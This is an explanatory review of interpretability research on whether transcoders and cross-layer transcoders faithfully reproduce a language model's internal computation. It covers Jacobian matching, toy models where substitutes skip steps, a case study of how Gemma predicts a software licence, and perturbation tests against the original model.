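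To detect such features, Olah compared how much a feature writes along the direction of $p$ with the most it writes to any one of the first three outputs. The datapoint feature above writes 1 to each of the three, so it writes $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.73, along $p$, an excess of 0.73 over what it writes to any one output. An ordinary feature that writes 1 to a single output writes only about 0.58 along $p$, which is less than 1, so it has no excess.

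The new feature reduces the sparsity penalty. At $p$, the original's solution needs three active features, one for each 1 in the input, while the datapoint feature does the same work alone. If each active feature costs about $\lambda$ and $p$ makes up a fraction $f$ of the data, the average saving per input is about

$$\lambda \times f \times (3 - 1) = 2\lambda f .$$

With $f = 0.05$, that is a tenth of the cost of one active feature.

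The saving reduces accuracy on other inputs, because the three ordinary features must now be inactive at $p$. Olah found that they had rotated to become inactive there. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ could become $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.6x_2 - 0.6x_3)$, which is off at $p$ and still correct when only $x_1$ is nonzero. But if $x_2$ is −0.5 and all other inputs are zero, this feature adds 0.3 to the first output, which should be zero.

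This is why memorization requires both repetition and sparsity pressure. If $p$ is rare, the saving is too small to make up for errors elsewhere. Without a sparsity penalty, there is no saving, since the ordinary features already reproduce $p$ exactly. Olah varied the two conditions and found that memorization depended on their product, which is consistent with the formula for the saving.

### Comparing slopes as well as outputs

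The transcoder's output at $p$ is correct, but the slopes in its Jacobian are wrong. For the first three inputs and outputs, the Jacobians of the original layer and of the transcoder with $a = 1$ are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If $x_1$ rises from 1 to 1.1, the original's output becomes $(1.1, 1, 1)$, because each output depends only on its own input. The transcoder's output becomes $(1.1, 1.1, 1.1)$, because a single feature produces all three.

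The Jacobian is a natural way to compare mechanisms within one layer. The weights themselves are less suitable, because a network can change them without changing what it computes. For example, it can put its neurons in a different order, or double a neuron's input weights and halve its output weights. Neither change affects the Jacobian. For a layer of ReLU units with reading directions $r_i$ and writing directions $w_i$,

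$$J(x) = \sum_{i \text{ active at } x} w_i\, r_i^{\top} .$$

Computed at many inputs, the Jacobian therefore reflects both what the units read and write and which of them are active together.

Olah proposes *Jacobian matching*, which adds the squared difference between the two matrices to the training loss:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}} \rVert_F^2$$

This is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. At $p$ it equals 6, even though the reconstruction error is zero. Calculating it in full for a real model would take a lot of computation, because with a 4,000-dimensional stream, each Jacobian has 16 million entries for every token. Training can instead multiply both matrices by a random vector $v$ and compare the results, because the average of $\lVert (J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}})\,v \rVert^2$ over many such vectors is proportional to the full penalty.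 In the example, if each entry of $v$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the squared norm is 12 for a quarter of the vectors and 4 for the rest, which averages to 6.

When Olah trained the transcoder with this extra term, the datapoint feature disappeared. The features for the first three inputs were still slightly rotated, so the transcoder didn't recover the original's features exactly.

Olah also saw transcoders satisfy the new term by manipulating their gradients with features that had large weights and very negative biases. These features were barely active but had steep slopes. For example, a feature could read $100x_1 - 99.9$ and write 0.01 times its activation. At $x_1 = 1$ it adds only 0.001 to the output, but it adds 1 to the slope. A penalty on the sum of activations is small for such a feature, while a penalty on the number of active features counts it like any other. The tanh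 penalty helped because it is closer to a count. Olah suggests also penalizing each feature's contribution to the Jacobian, which depends on the product of its input and output weights. In this example the product is 100 × 0.01, or 1, so the penalty would be the same as for an ordinary feature with the same slope.

Superposition causes a different problem, because matching the original model's Jacobian exactly may not be desirable. Suppose the original model spreads one feature over ten neurons, which also help to represent other things. When that feature is active, the layer responds strongly to changes along one direction and weakly along about nine others. The weak responses are side effects of sharing neurons, so a transcoder that reproduced them would be copying interference. Olah therefore recommends moving closer to the original's Jacobian without aiming for a perfect match. The remaining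 difference is then hard to interpret, since the transcoder could be harmlessly omitting interference or using the wrong mechanism.

Olah calls the note "very preliminary" and asks readers to treat it like a colleague's first results at a lab meeting. The toy model shows that unfaithfulness can arise in a simple setting, but not how often it arises in language models. Real training text contains repeated passages, such as software licences, and every transcoder is trained under sparsity pressure. But language models also memorize repeated text, so a feature that responds only to a licence could accurately copy something in the original model.

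Measurements on real models are beginning to appear. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* finds that in Gemma 3 4B, most of the agreement between the two Jacobians comes from features that closely match single neurons. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still describes Jacobian matching as a proposed solution.

### Simplified models that fail on new inputs

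Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) had already found evidence, in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, that a simplified model can agree with the original transformer on familiar data and diverge elsewhere. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The models had to predict closing brackets at least 10 positions after the matching opening bracket. They seemed to use the first layer to calculate nesting depth and the second to find the most recent unmatched bracket.

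Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's queries and keys, the vectors that determine where attention goes. They found the main directions of these vectors in 1,000 training sequences and discarded the rest. With only four of the 32 dimensions left, the simplified model matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on bracket patterns seen in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often differed from it. A researcher who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalizes.

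Friedman and colleagues also tried a simplification that had the opposite effect. They made the second layer give all its attention to the highest-scoring token. This version closely matched the original in every test except on sequences nested more deeply than in training, where the original's accuracy was about 75% and the simplified model did slightly better. The simplification didn't depend on training data, so fitting it to more varied text could not have corrected the mismatch.

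The pattern also appeared, less uniformly, in four-layer models trained on Java functions to predict the next character of code. When Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head at a time, predictions agreed with the original model's more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. Agreement did not clearly differ between ordinary Java and Java with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. The gap between Java and the other languages was largest for closing brackets and for names that had already appeared in the function. Simplifying one head that seemed to copy repeated names reduced agreement on those names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

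Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplifications keep the features that account for the most variance. In the bracket model, for instance, an eight-dimensional version captured whether the nesting depth was odd or even but missed finer distinctions. Coarse features may be enough for easy, familiar inputs, while new inputs require rarer or more weakly represented features.

The same could happen with transcoders, since squared reconstruction error also gives the most weight to directions with high variance. But Friedman and colleagues didn't test transcoders or SAEs, and their models were small. Their simplified models also kept the original's weights and lost information, whereas Olah's transcoder learned a feature absent from the original. The study is therefore stronger evidence that agreement on familiar data can be misleading than that substitute models introduce new mechanisms.

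### Whether it matters if the outputs always agree

Some researchers think unfaithfulness matters only if it makes circuits give wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. Georg Lange debated this with a reader who held that view, after he and his colleagues published an early account of *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*. The reader asked for a demonstration using inputs outside the toy model's training set.

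Lange agreed that a faithful substitute should behave like the original on other data, but he considers faithfulness a stronger requirement. Two networks could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would always match, but a circuit found in one would not explain how the other works. In reply to another comment, he wrote that the purpose of a CLT is to teach researchers how the original solved the task, so perfect reconstruction is not enough.

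The reader's standard has the advantage that researchers can test it without deciding what counts as the same mechanism. That decision is difficult because every sparse transcoder differs from the original MLP when compared neuron by neuron, so anyone who asks for the same steps has to choose a level of detail for the comparison. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar choice between accepting any explanation that lets researchers predict or control the model and insisting on a unique one.

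But nobody can test every input. Knowing the mechanism is often the best reason to expect two models to agree on untested inputs, so evidence about internal steps is useful even to someone who cares only about predictions.

The steps also matter when researchers want to change a model. In the earlier example, the original adds 2 and then doubles, while the substitute doubles and then adds 4. Their outputs match on every input, but adding 1 to the value between the two steps raises the original's output by 2 and the substitute's by 1. A researcher who used the substitute to plan an edit to the original would misjudge the size of the effect. The reader could accept this example by treating an edited activation as another kind of unfamiliar input. The disagreement would then cover only procedures that respond identically to every input and every corresponding edit, and it is hard to say how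 their mechanisms would still differ.

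## Cross-layer transcoders that skip intermediate steps

In Olah's toy model, a transcoder's computation differed from the original's within a single layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can also differ across layers, by replacing several successive steps with one. Its features can do this because they write to several layers, which also makes its circuits shorter and easier to follow.

### One feature for a repeated signal

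Suppose a model recognizes a city in an early layer, and later MLPs keep adding the same information to the residual stream. Per-layer transcoders need a separate feature for the city at each layer, and the attribution graph shows a chain in which each feature activates the next. Ameisen and colleagues call this amplification. A cross-layer transcoder can represent the whole chain with one feature that reads the residual stream early and writes to all the later layers.

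*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) had already described this advantage. Crosscoders are a family of sparse networks that read from or write to several layers, and the CLT is one of them. In a hypothetical example, two features persist through five layers, and a third, computed from them, is present in the last three. SAEs at each layer need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features to describe this, while an ideal crosscoder needs three. If a layer-10 feature depends on a layer-1 feature's output, a researcher can connect the two directly, without tracing the signal through every layer in between. Lindsey and colleagues warned that the resulting causal description probably differs from the original model's.

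To measure the gain, Ameisen and colleagues calculated the average length of the paths from the token embeddings to the output, weighting each path by its strength. For example, if 70% of the influence travels along paths with two edges and 30% along paths with three, the average is 2.3. The CLT also averaged 2.3 on a prompt about capital cities, compared with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders. Shorter paths have fewer steps to interpret and are less likely to break, since a chain of seven features can't be traced if the transcoder at one layer lacks the relevant feature.

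Their example also shows that a CLT can leave out interactions between features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in layer 1. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. The CLT graph shows none of this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model also works this way, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here.

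### Parallel work and successive steps

Whether a single feature can accurately describe several layers depends on how those layers work together. Each MLP adds its output to the same residual stream, so two neighbouring MLPs can work almost in parallel. For example, both might detect A, with the first writing 60% of a signal C and the second writing the other 40%. This joint computation of one feature by several layers is called *cross-layer superposition*. A CLT feature that reads A once and writes to both layers' outputs describes it well.

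In a multi-step circuit, the first MLP uses A to compute B, and the second uses B to compute C. The correct graph is A → B → C. A CLT can instead have features that read A and write both B and C, so its graph shows A → B and A → C, with no connection from B to C. If B and C follow from A in the same way throughout the training data, the CLT reproduces both layers perfectly.

A researcher can distinguish the two cases by removing the first MLP's contribution from the second MLP's input in the original model, while leaving it in the rest of the residual stream. If the layers work in parallel, the second MLP still writes its 40% of C. If they form a chain, the second MLP no longer receives B and can't compute C. Removing the first MLP's output everywhere is less informative, because C would weaken in both cases.

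Georg Lange and colleagues, who propose this test in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, also suggest comparing directions. They argue that if the first layer writes in a direction nearly perpendicular to the later layer's, it is computing something new rather than reinforcing the same feature. This is weaker evidence than the intervention, because Lindsey and colleagues found that the directions of crosscoder features often drift from layer to layer. One feature in their study persisted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly.

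The number of layers a feature writes to isn't a reliable sign of parallel work either. *fmxcoders* studies crosscoders that read from many layers. It reports that the features' writing vectors are spread evenly across layers, even though only one or two layers, on average, drive each feature's activation.

### A two-step circuit that the CLT turned into one step

Lange and colleagues built a small model whose circuit they knew because they had set its weights by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The result is true if a differs from b and c differs from d. The model has two MLPs and no attention. The four neurons of the first MLP compare the inputs:

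$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \qquad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The single neuron of the second MLP combines the comparisons:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

For one true and one false input, the values are as follows.

| a, b, c, d | e | f | g | h | e + f + g + h − 1 | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 (true) |
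| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (false) |

In the first row both pairs differ, so two first-layer neurons are active and their sum is large enough to activate $i$. In the second row $c$ equals $d$, so only $e$ is active and $i$ stays at zero.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed the outputs of both MLPs perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. It used only eight first-layer features, with about two active per input on average. Four of them corresponded to the four true inputs and wrote the intermediate values and the final result directly. The other four each detected a pair of equal inputs and cancelled values that should have been zero.

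It is easy to write down a feature that takes such a shortcut:

$$k = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3)$$

For the true input in the table, the sum of the first four terms is 4, so $k$ is 1. Each changed input lowers the sum by 2, so $k$ is 0 for the other 15 inputs. If the feature writes 1 to $e$ and $h$ at the first layer and 1 to $i$ at the second, it reproduces both layers for this input. The trained features weren't this tidy, but they also computed $i$ directly from the inputs, without using $e$, $f$, $g$ or $h$.

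Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed the outputs perfectly, but they kept both steps. The second transcoder can produce $i$ only from features of its own layer. It learned to read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, although $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ were still in the stream. Its features were active only for the true inputs.

Blocking the first MLP's outputs from reaching the second MLP affects the two circuits differently. The original model then computes $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(0-1) = 0$ even for the true input. In the CLT, $i$ stays at 1 because no active feature reads those outputs. A researcher relying on the CLT would conclude that the connection between the MLPs doesn't matter, even though the original model can't work without it.

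### Why the sparsity penalty favours the shortcut

Both substitutes reconstruct the toy model perfectly, so only the sparsity penalty can favour one circuit over the other. For each true input, three neurons are active in the original model, two in the first layer and one in the second, while only one feature is active in the CLT.

A shallow network can approximate a deep computation, but it usually needs many more units. This doesn't necessarily push a CLT towards the original steps, because the penalty depends on the features that are active, and a CLT can have many specialized features that are rarely active. Some first-layer features must be active anyway to reproduce the first layer's output, and a CLT can also use them to write to later layers with little extra penalty.

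In a TopK CLT, which limits only the number of active features, those extra writing vectors are free. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues used does include the length of the writing vectors, but it first joins all of a feature's vectors into one long vector. If a feature has nine vectors of length $d$, the joined vector has length

$$\sqrt{9d^2} = 3d .$$

The vectors of nine separate features, with one vector each, have a total length of $9d$. Before the tanh function is applied, the sparsity penalty for a single feature that writes to nine layers is therefore a third of the penalty for nine equally active features that write to one layer each.

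The tanh function makes the difference larger when features are strongly active. Suppose the number inside tanh is 1 for a feature with a single vector. Ignoring the overall constant $\lambda$, the total penalty for nine such features is $9\tanh(1)$, or about 6.9, while the penalty for one feature with nine vectors is $\tanh(3)$, or just under 1.

A CLT won't necessarily skip steps. To skip steps, an early feature has to predict what the later layers compute, and if it can't do this accurately from the early stream, the reconstruction loss rises. The risk is greatest when the outcome of a long computation is predictable from simple properties of the input, as in memorized text.

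### Early layers in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

If cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) move computation into early layers, those layers should have more active features than later ones. Lange and colleagues tested this by training a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small. They used 100 million tokens of web text and 10,000 features per layer, with a target of 12 to 15 active features per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the per-layer transcoders, the number was similar across layers.

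They trained the per-layer transcoders jointly on the summed loss of all layers, as in the CLT. Training could have produced an uneven distribution here too if some layers were harder to describe. Since it didn't, the CLT's imbalance probably comes from its ability to write across layers.

However, a faithful CLT could also have more active features in early layers. If the original model repeats a signal through 11 layers, a CLT needs to detect it only once, as its designers intended. The later layers would have fewer active features even if the CLT preserved every step of the original computation. Lange and colleagues concede that a feature that truly persists through many layers can look identical to a shortcut past them.

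They also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts, split equally among memorized passages, prompts they had written, and sentences from the internet. In each graph, they added up the positive edges from each layer's features to the most likely next token. With per-layer transcoders, all the layers contributed about equally to the total. With the CLT, nearly all of the total came from features in the first two layers.

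This comparison is less controlled than the one on GPT-2, because it used publicly available substitutes from two different sources. A CLT feature also acts at layers beyond the one it reads from. Its edge to the output adds up what it writes at every later layer, so a feature that reads at layer 1 but mostly writes at layer 20 counts as an early contribution. The concentration does show that the CLT determines much of its output early, but it doesn't establish whether the original model does.

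### Two explanations of a software licence

Lange and colleagues investigated how Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" in the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", which comes from the MIT licence used for a lot of open-source software. The two substitutes led to very different explanations.

In the per-layer graph, two groups of late features combined to make "sell" almost certain. One group promoted forms of the word, such as "sold", "selling" and "sale". The other was active on lists of present-tense verbs and promoted more verbs in that tense. The present-tense features received input from the verbs in the list and from features for legal and software text. The features for "sell" received input from a circuit that recognized "and/or", from another that recognized software licences, and directly from words specific to the MIT licence. According to this graph, the model uses its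 general knowledge of grammar and adds a small memorized correction that selects the right verb.

The CLT graph also had a feature that promoted forms of "sell" and one that was active at exactly the commas in this list of verbs. But these two features got most of their input directly from features in the first two layers, which either identified individual tokens or were active almost regardless of the text. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the present-tense group. If this graph is accurate, the model looks up a memorized continuation, and grammar plays no separate part.

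The researchers then tested whether the present-tense features were specific to the licence. A language model wrote 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 controls without them. The features were active in the expected places in 11 of the 20 lists and in none of the controls. When they steered the features to −0.7 times their original strength, Gemma predicted "selling" instead of "sell". They also wrote an imaginary licence with a similar list of verbs. The same features were active, and steering them moved the prediction towards participles such as "publishing" and "printing".

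These results are good evidence that Gemma can use the directions these features write to control verb form, and not only in one memorized text. They are weaker evidence that the model relies on these directions for the MIT licence, because changing a direction can affect a prediction even if the model would have made the same prediction without it. The features also missed nearly half of the lists, so they don't represent present-tense lists in general.

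The difference matters for predicting how the model would behave on an altered licence. If the per-layer account is right, changing the earlier verbs to participles should make "selling" more likely, because the grammatical features would respond to the new form. If the model only looks up the text, the change might prevent it from recognizing the passage.

### The case for the CLT

Nobody knows the true circuit for "sell" in Gemma, so the CLT could be right. Lange and colleagues mention that the model may predict memorized text by a shallow lookup, while the per-layer transcoders introduce intermediate features that the model doesn't use. Comparing two substitutes can show that at least one is misleading, but not which one.

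The CLT might also have missed the present-tense features for an ordinary reason, such as having too few features or too little training, as a reader objected when the researchers first published their results. Lange replied that he didn't regard the omission as a one-off error, because the sparsity penalty encourages CLTs to miss features in the middle layers. He said the team was working on more case studies and couldn't yet explain why CLTs fail on memorized sequences, which he had expected to be the simplest. If CLTs reproduce memorized text poorly, their explanations of how a model recalls it are less trustworthy.

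The toy model has a known circuit, but it is unusually easy to replace with a lookup table. There are only 16 possible inputs, and the CLT had 32 features in its first layer alone, enough to give each input two. As the problem grows, a lookup table grows much faster than the circuit. With $n$ pairs of inputs instead of two, the same two-step design needs $2n+1$ neurons, while a lookup table needs a feature for each of the $2^n$ inputs that make the output true. For 10 pairs, that is 21 neurons or 1,024 features, and for 20 pairs, 41 neurons or more than a million features.

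No CLT could therefore store a lookup table for every possible text. But a CLT only has to match the original model on its training text, where some combinations of words are very common and most never occur. With millions of features, it could memorize the common cases and keep the original's steps for the rest. The toy model shows that training can produce this shortcut, but it can't show how often this happens in a language model.

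Unfamiliar inputs could reveal some of these shortcuts. In the toy model, the original circuit and a lookup table made from features like $k$ agree on all 16 training inputs, but they differ when $a$ is 2 instead of 1, with $b=-1$ and $c=d=1$. In the original model, $e$ is then 2 and $i$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(2-1)$, or 1. The lookup table gives zero because the sum inside the matching features is 3 − 3.

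In language models, testing a CLT feature by feature is harder. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that most CLT features in circuits for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B have no effect when removed one at a time. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama had any effect. Lange and colleagues found CLT features harder to steer than expected, and often couldn't reproduce with CLTs what they had found with per-layer transcoders. Neither result proves the CLTs skipped steps, since several features may carry the same information.

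A larger model with known internal units would provide a better test. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes one and uses it to compare transcoders with SAEs. The transcoder's writing directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true ones, compared with 0.47 for the SAE's. Accurate directions wouldn't rule out skipped steps, though, because a CLT could recover every direction and still connect the features in the wrong order.

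### Changing the penalty or the reach of features

Lange and colleagues think the most promising remedy is to change the sparsity penalty. The new penalty would add up the lengths of a feature's writing vectors instead of concatenating the vectors and taking the length of the result. Nine vectors of length $d$ would then count as $9d$, the same as nine separate features. They had not trained a CLT this way when they proposed it. Lindsey and colleagues had used summed lengths in their crosscoders, but noted that the concatenated length gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the total number of active features. The remedy might therefore make a CLT less sparse or less accurate.

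Jakob Hansen, who trained CLTs for Qwen 3, reported in a comment that summing the lengths made little difference to how active features were distributed across layers. But the lengths of the writing vectors varied more, which made it harder to choose the constant inside tanh. He suggested adding a separate penalty on those lengths.

The tanh function may help explain why the change had so little effect. If the number inside tanh is 1 for a single vector, the penalty for nine vectors is $\tanh(3)$ with the joined length and $\tanh(9)$ with summed lengths, both almost exactly 1. The change matters more for weakly active features. If the number for a single vector is 0.1, the penalty rises from $\tanh(0.3)$, or 0.29, to $\tanh(0.9)$, or 0.72. To penalize strongly active features for each layer they write to, training would have to apply tanh to each vector separately and add the results. Hansen's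 comment briefly reports an informal experiment in which he measured only the distribution of features, so the CLTs may have become more faithful in ways he didn't test.

Another proposal is to limit how far a feature can write, for example to the next five layers. This would prevent an early feature from determining the output of the whole network and would also save memory. In a model with 80 layers, a full CLT needs 3,240 matrices to connect each layer to itself and all later ones, while one with a five-layer limit needs about 400. But the limit would also split signals that really persist for longer, and a feature could still skip steps within its range. In the toy model, the shortcut spans two layers, so only a return to per-layer transcoders would prevent it.

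Lindsey and colleagues had tried a similar limit on crosscoders, hoping to keep most of the benefit with less computation. The loss kept improving as they widened the range from one layer to all 18. A limited crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller unlimited one trained with the same amount of computation. So limiting the range of a CLT would probably make it less accurate, and the best limit would depend on how much accuracy a researcher would give up to lower the risk of skipped steps.

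Lange and colleagues also suggest penalizing large differences in the number of active features between layers, but some layers may do less than others, and such a penalty could force a CLT to learn spurious features for them. A more direct option is to reward features whose activations follow those of the original neurons in the same layer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* offers some early support for this idea. It found that in two public CLTs, the features that write most across layers tend to resemble individual neurons least. But many neurons are polysemantic, so features that follow them too closely could be just as hard to interpret.

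## Perturbation tests against the original model

An attribution graph describes how transcoder features interact in the local replacement model, which matches the original model on one prompt. To check whether the graph also describes the original, researchers change the original's activations along a feature's direction and see whether the effects match the graph. Suppose the graph shows that feature A excites feature B, B excites C, and C promotes the word "Austin". If the original works this way, suppressing A's direction should weaken B and C and make "Austin" less likely. Running this test only in the local replacement model wouldn't show whether the graph describes the original, because researchers derive the graph from the replacement model.

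### One test, step by step

Ameisen and colleagues ran such tests on the acronym prompt that their 18-layer research model completes with "DAG". They grouped the features that respond to the word "Analytics". In the graph, this group acts on the output mostly through later features that promote an A as the second letter, then "DA", then "DAG". Suppressing the group should therefore weaken those later features and lower the probability of "DAG".

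To intervene, they take the original model's MLP outputs on the prompt and change only the part that the chosen feature accounts for:

$$y_\ell' = y_\ell + (M-1)\,z\,w_\ell$$

Here $z$ is the feature's activation, $w_\ell$ is the vector it writes to layer $\ell$, and $M$ is the steering factor. Setting $M$ to 0 removes the feature's contribution. For this prompt $M$ is −1, which reverses the contribution. The original model's layers then compute the rest of the forward pass, with attention patterns frozen at their earlier values.

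Finally, the researchers compared the activations of the later features before and after the intervention. Suppressing the features for each word weakened the features for that word's initial. Suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for "DA", as the graph implied.

Cross-layer features complicate the intervention. Suppose a feature writes 1 to layer 2 and 1 to layer 3, but in the original model the layer-3 output is caused by the layer-2 output. If a researcher subtracts 1 at both layers during an ordinary forward pass, the layer-3 output falls by 2 instead of 1, because it loses 1 from the change in its input and another 1 from the subtraction.

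Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with *constrained patching*. They calculate the altered MLP outputs once for every layer up to a chosen one, then hold them fixed. The original model computes normally only after that layer. In *iterative patching*, an alternative, they recompute the transcoder features inside the range, so the change can also have indirect effects there. But the transcoders, rather than the original model, compute these effects, and repeated encoding and decoding adds errors.

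For SAE features, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) keeps reconstruction error out of the measurement by using the unedited reconstruction as the baseline.

Ameisen and colleagues ran two more tests on the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The graph for this prompt has one path from the name and another from the words "plays" and "sport". Suppressing the features on either path greatly lowered the logit of "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the features on the other path, as expected if the paths are parallel.

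The other test was on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which correctly answers 95 to 36+59. The graph has separate paths for the last digit and for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 in 36 weakened the last-digit path, left the other mostly intact, and changed the answer to 98. Suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 changed the answer to 91. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the last digit of 98, since 9 plus 9 is 18, but not that of 91, since 6 plus 6 is 12. The graph correctly separated the two paths but didn't explain both new answers.

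### Does the feature affect the output?

Case studies test a few hand-picked groups of features. For a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues ablated, or removed, every feature in turn on 20 prompts. They measured the KL divergence between the original model's predictions with and without each ablation, then compared it with three possible predictors: the feature's activation, the weight of its direct edge to the output, and its influence, which adds up all paths through the graph.

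Influence predicted the effects of ablation best, followed by direct edges and then activation. This result supports using influence to decide which features to keep when pruning a graph. It doesn't show that the graph's paths are correct, because a feature could have the expected total effect on the output through a different path.

### Does it affect another named feature?

A graph also implies which features depend on which others. Ameisen and colleagues again ablated every feature on 20 prompts and recorded how much each downstream feature's activation changed relative to its original value. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the influences in the graph was 0.72.

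Spearman correlation compares rankings, so 0.72 means that features with more influence usually had larger effects. It doesn't measure whether the effects were as large as the graph implied. If the graph implied changes of 10, 20 and 30% and the real changes were 1, 2 and 90%, the correlation would still be 1. Because influence has no sign, Ameisen and colleagues also used absolute values, so the correlation doesn't show whether features rose or fell as expected.

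Relatively few pairs had high influence and no effect, or low influence and a large effect. A strong edge in a graph is therefore a reasonable guide to what an ablation will do in the original model, at least for the model and prompts tested.

### Does the whole local replacement model respond as the original does?

The most demanding test applies the same perturbation to both models and compares everything that changes. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed one token position at a time by adding a random direction to the residual stream, adding the direction that a feature reads, or changing an earlier feature. They consider the last the most realistic. Random directions may have little effect on the model, while the replacement model is most sensitive to the directions that features read.

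They froze attention patterns in both models and measured the change at each later layer by subtracting the unperturbed activations from the perturbed ones. One layer after the perturbation, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized mean squared error of about 0.4. For the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the cosine similarity was roughly 0.6 to 0.8 across layers and kinds of perturbation.

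A cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If the error is the squared distance between the two changes, divided by the squared length of the original's change, then it depends on the cosine similarity $c$ and the ratio of lengths $s$:

$$\text{error} = 1 + s^2 - 2sc$$

| Length of the replacement's change, relative to the original's | Error when cosine similarity is 0.8 |
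|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 18.0 |

The two averages are therefore about what one would expect if the replacement's changes had the right length but pointed in a somewhat wrong direction. A replacement that predicted no change would have an error of 1.

Agreement worsened substantially over later layers. The changes diverged gradually in direction, but so much in size that Ameisen and colleagues call the effect catastrophic. CLTs with more features did slightly worse on direction and worse on size, even though they reconstruct MLP outputs more accurately.

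Ameisen and colleagues suspect that normalization explains much of the divergence in size. The original model rescales the stream by its current length, while the local replacement model keeps the scale from the unperturbed run. Suppose the stream has length 10 and normalization divides it by its length. A perpendicular perturbation of length 20 increases the total length to about 22.4, so normalization shrinks the perturbation to 0.89. The local replacement model still divides by 10, which gives 2. The perturbation's normalized length can never exceed 1 in the original, but it has no limit in the replacement. The replacement's later layers then receive a stronger signal than they should, and may amplify it further.

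Per-layer transcoders and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) had broadly similar cosine similarities. Per-layer transcoders had lower normalized error after one layer, but in the largest ones errors accumulated slightly faster over several layers. The shorter paths in a CLT may reduce this accumulation, though they also let it skip steps in the original model's computation.

These results mean that the graph is a poor guide to the exact size of an effect many layers later, which limits how far a researcher can trust a long path in it. They don't contradict the successful case studies, which mostly checked whether a few groups of features went up or down.

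### What a successful test shows

Some perturbation tests are almost guaranteed to succeed. In the chain from A to B to C, the direct effect of A on B depends on the vector that A writes and the direction that B reads. If a researcher subtracts A's vector from the original model's residual stream and measures B with the same transcoder, B will fall by almost exactly the amount in the graph, because the result is mostly arithmetic on the transcoder's weights. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the changes in C and the output are the informative results, because they depend on how the original model's MLPs respond.

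Constrained patching can also hide skipped steps. In Georg Lange and colleagues' toy model, for example, a CLT feature writes both the intermediate comparisons and the final result. If a researcher removes everything the feature writes to both layers, the final result disappears, as the CLT's graph implies. But the intervention has overwritten the second MLP's output, so this doesn't show how the original model computed the final result.

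Removing only what the feature writes to the first layer would show the difference, because the original model needs the comparisons to compute the result and the CLT doesn't. A test is therefore stronger if its intervention stops before the disputed step than if it patches across it.

Two choices in Ameisen and colleagues' case studies also make the tests easier to pass. They usually perturbed groups of features, so a result for the group doesn't show that each feature in it has the right role. For each group, they also tried several ranges of layers and reported the one that lowered the target logit most, which makes the effect on the output look stronger than it typically is. The bias is probably smaller for the changes in other features, since they didn't use those changes to choose the range.

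Ameisen and colleagues also often had to set a feature to a negative multiple of its original value, because setting it to zero wasn't enough to change the prediction. In the acronym test, multiplying the single feature that promotes A as the second letter by −1 had only a minor effect, so they changed the factor to −5. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. For instance, similar features may carry the rest of the signal, and suppressing one feature more strongly could compensate for not suppressing the others.

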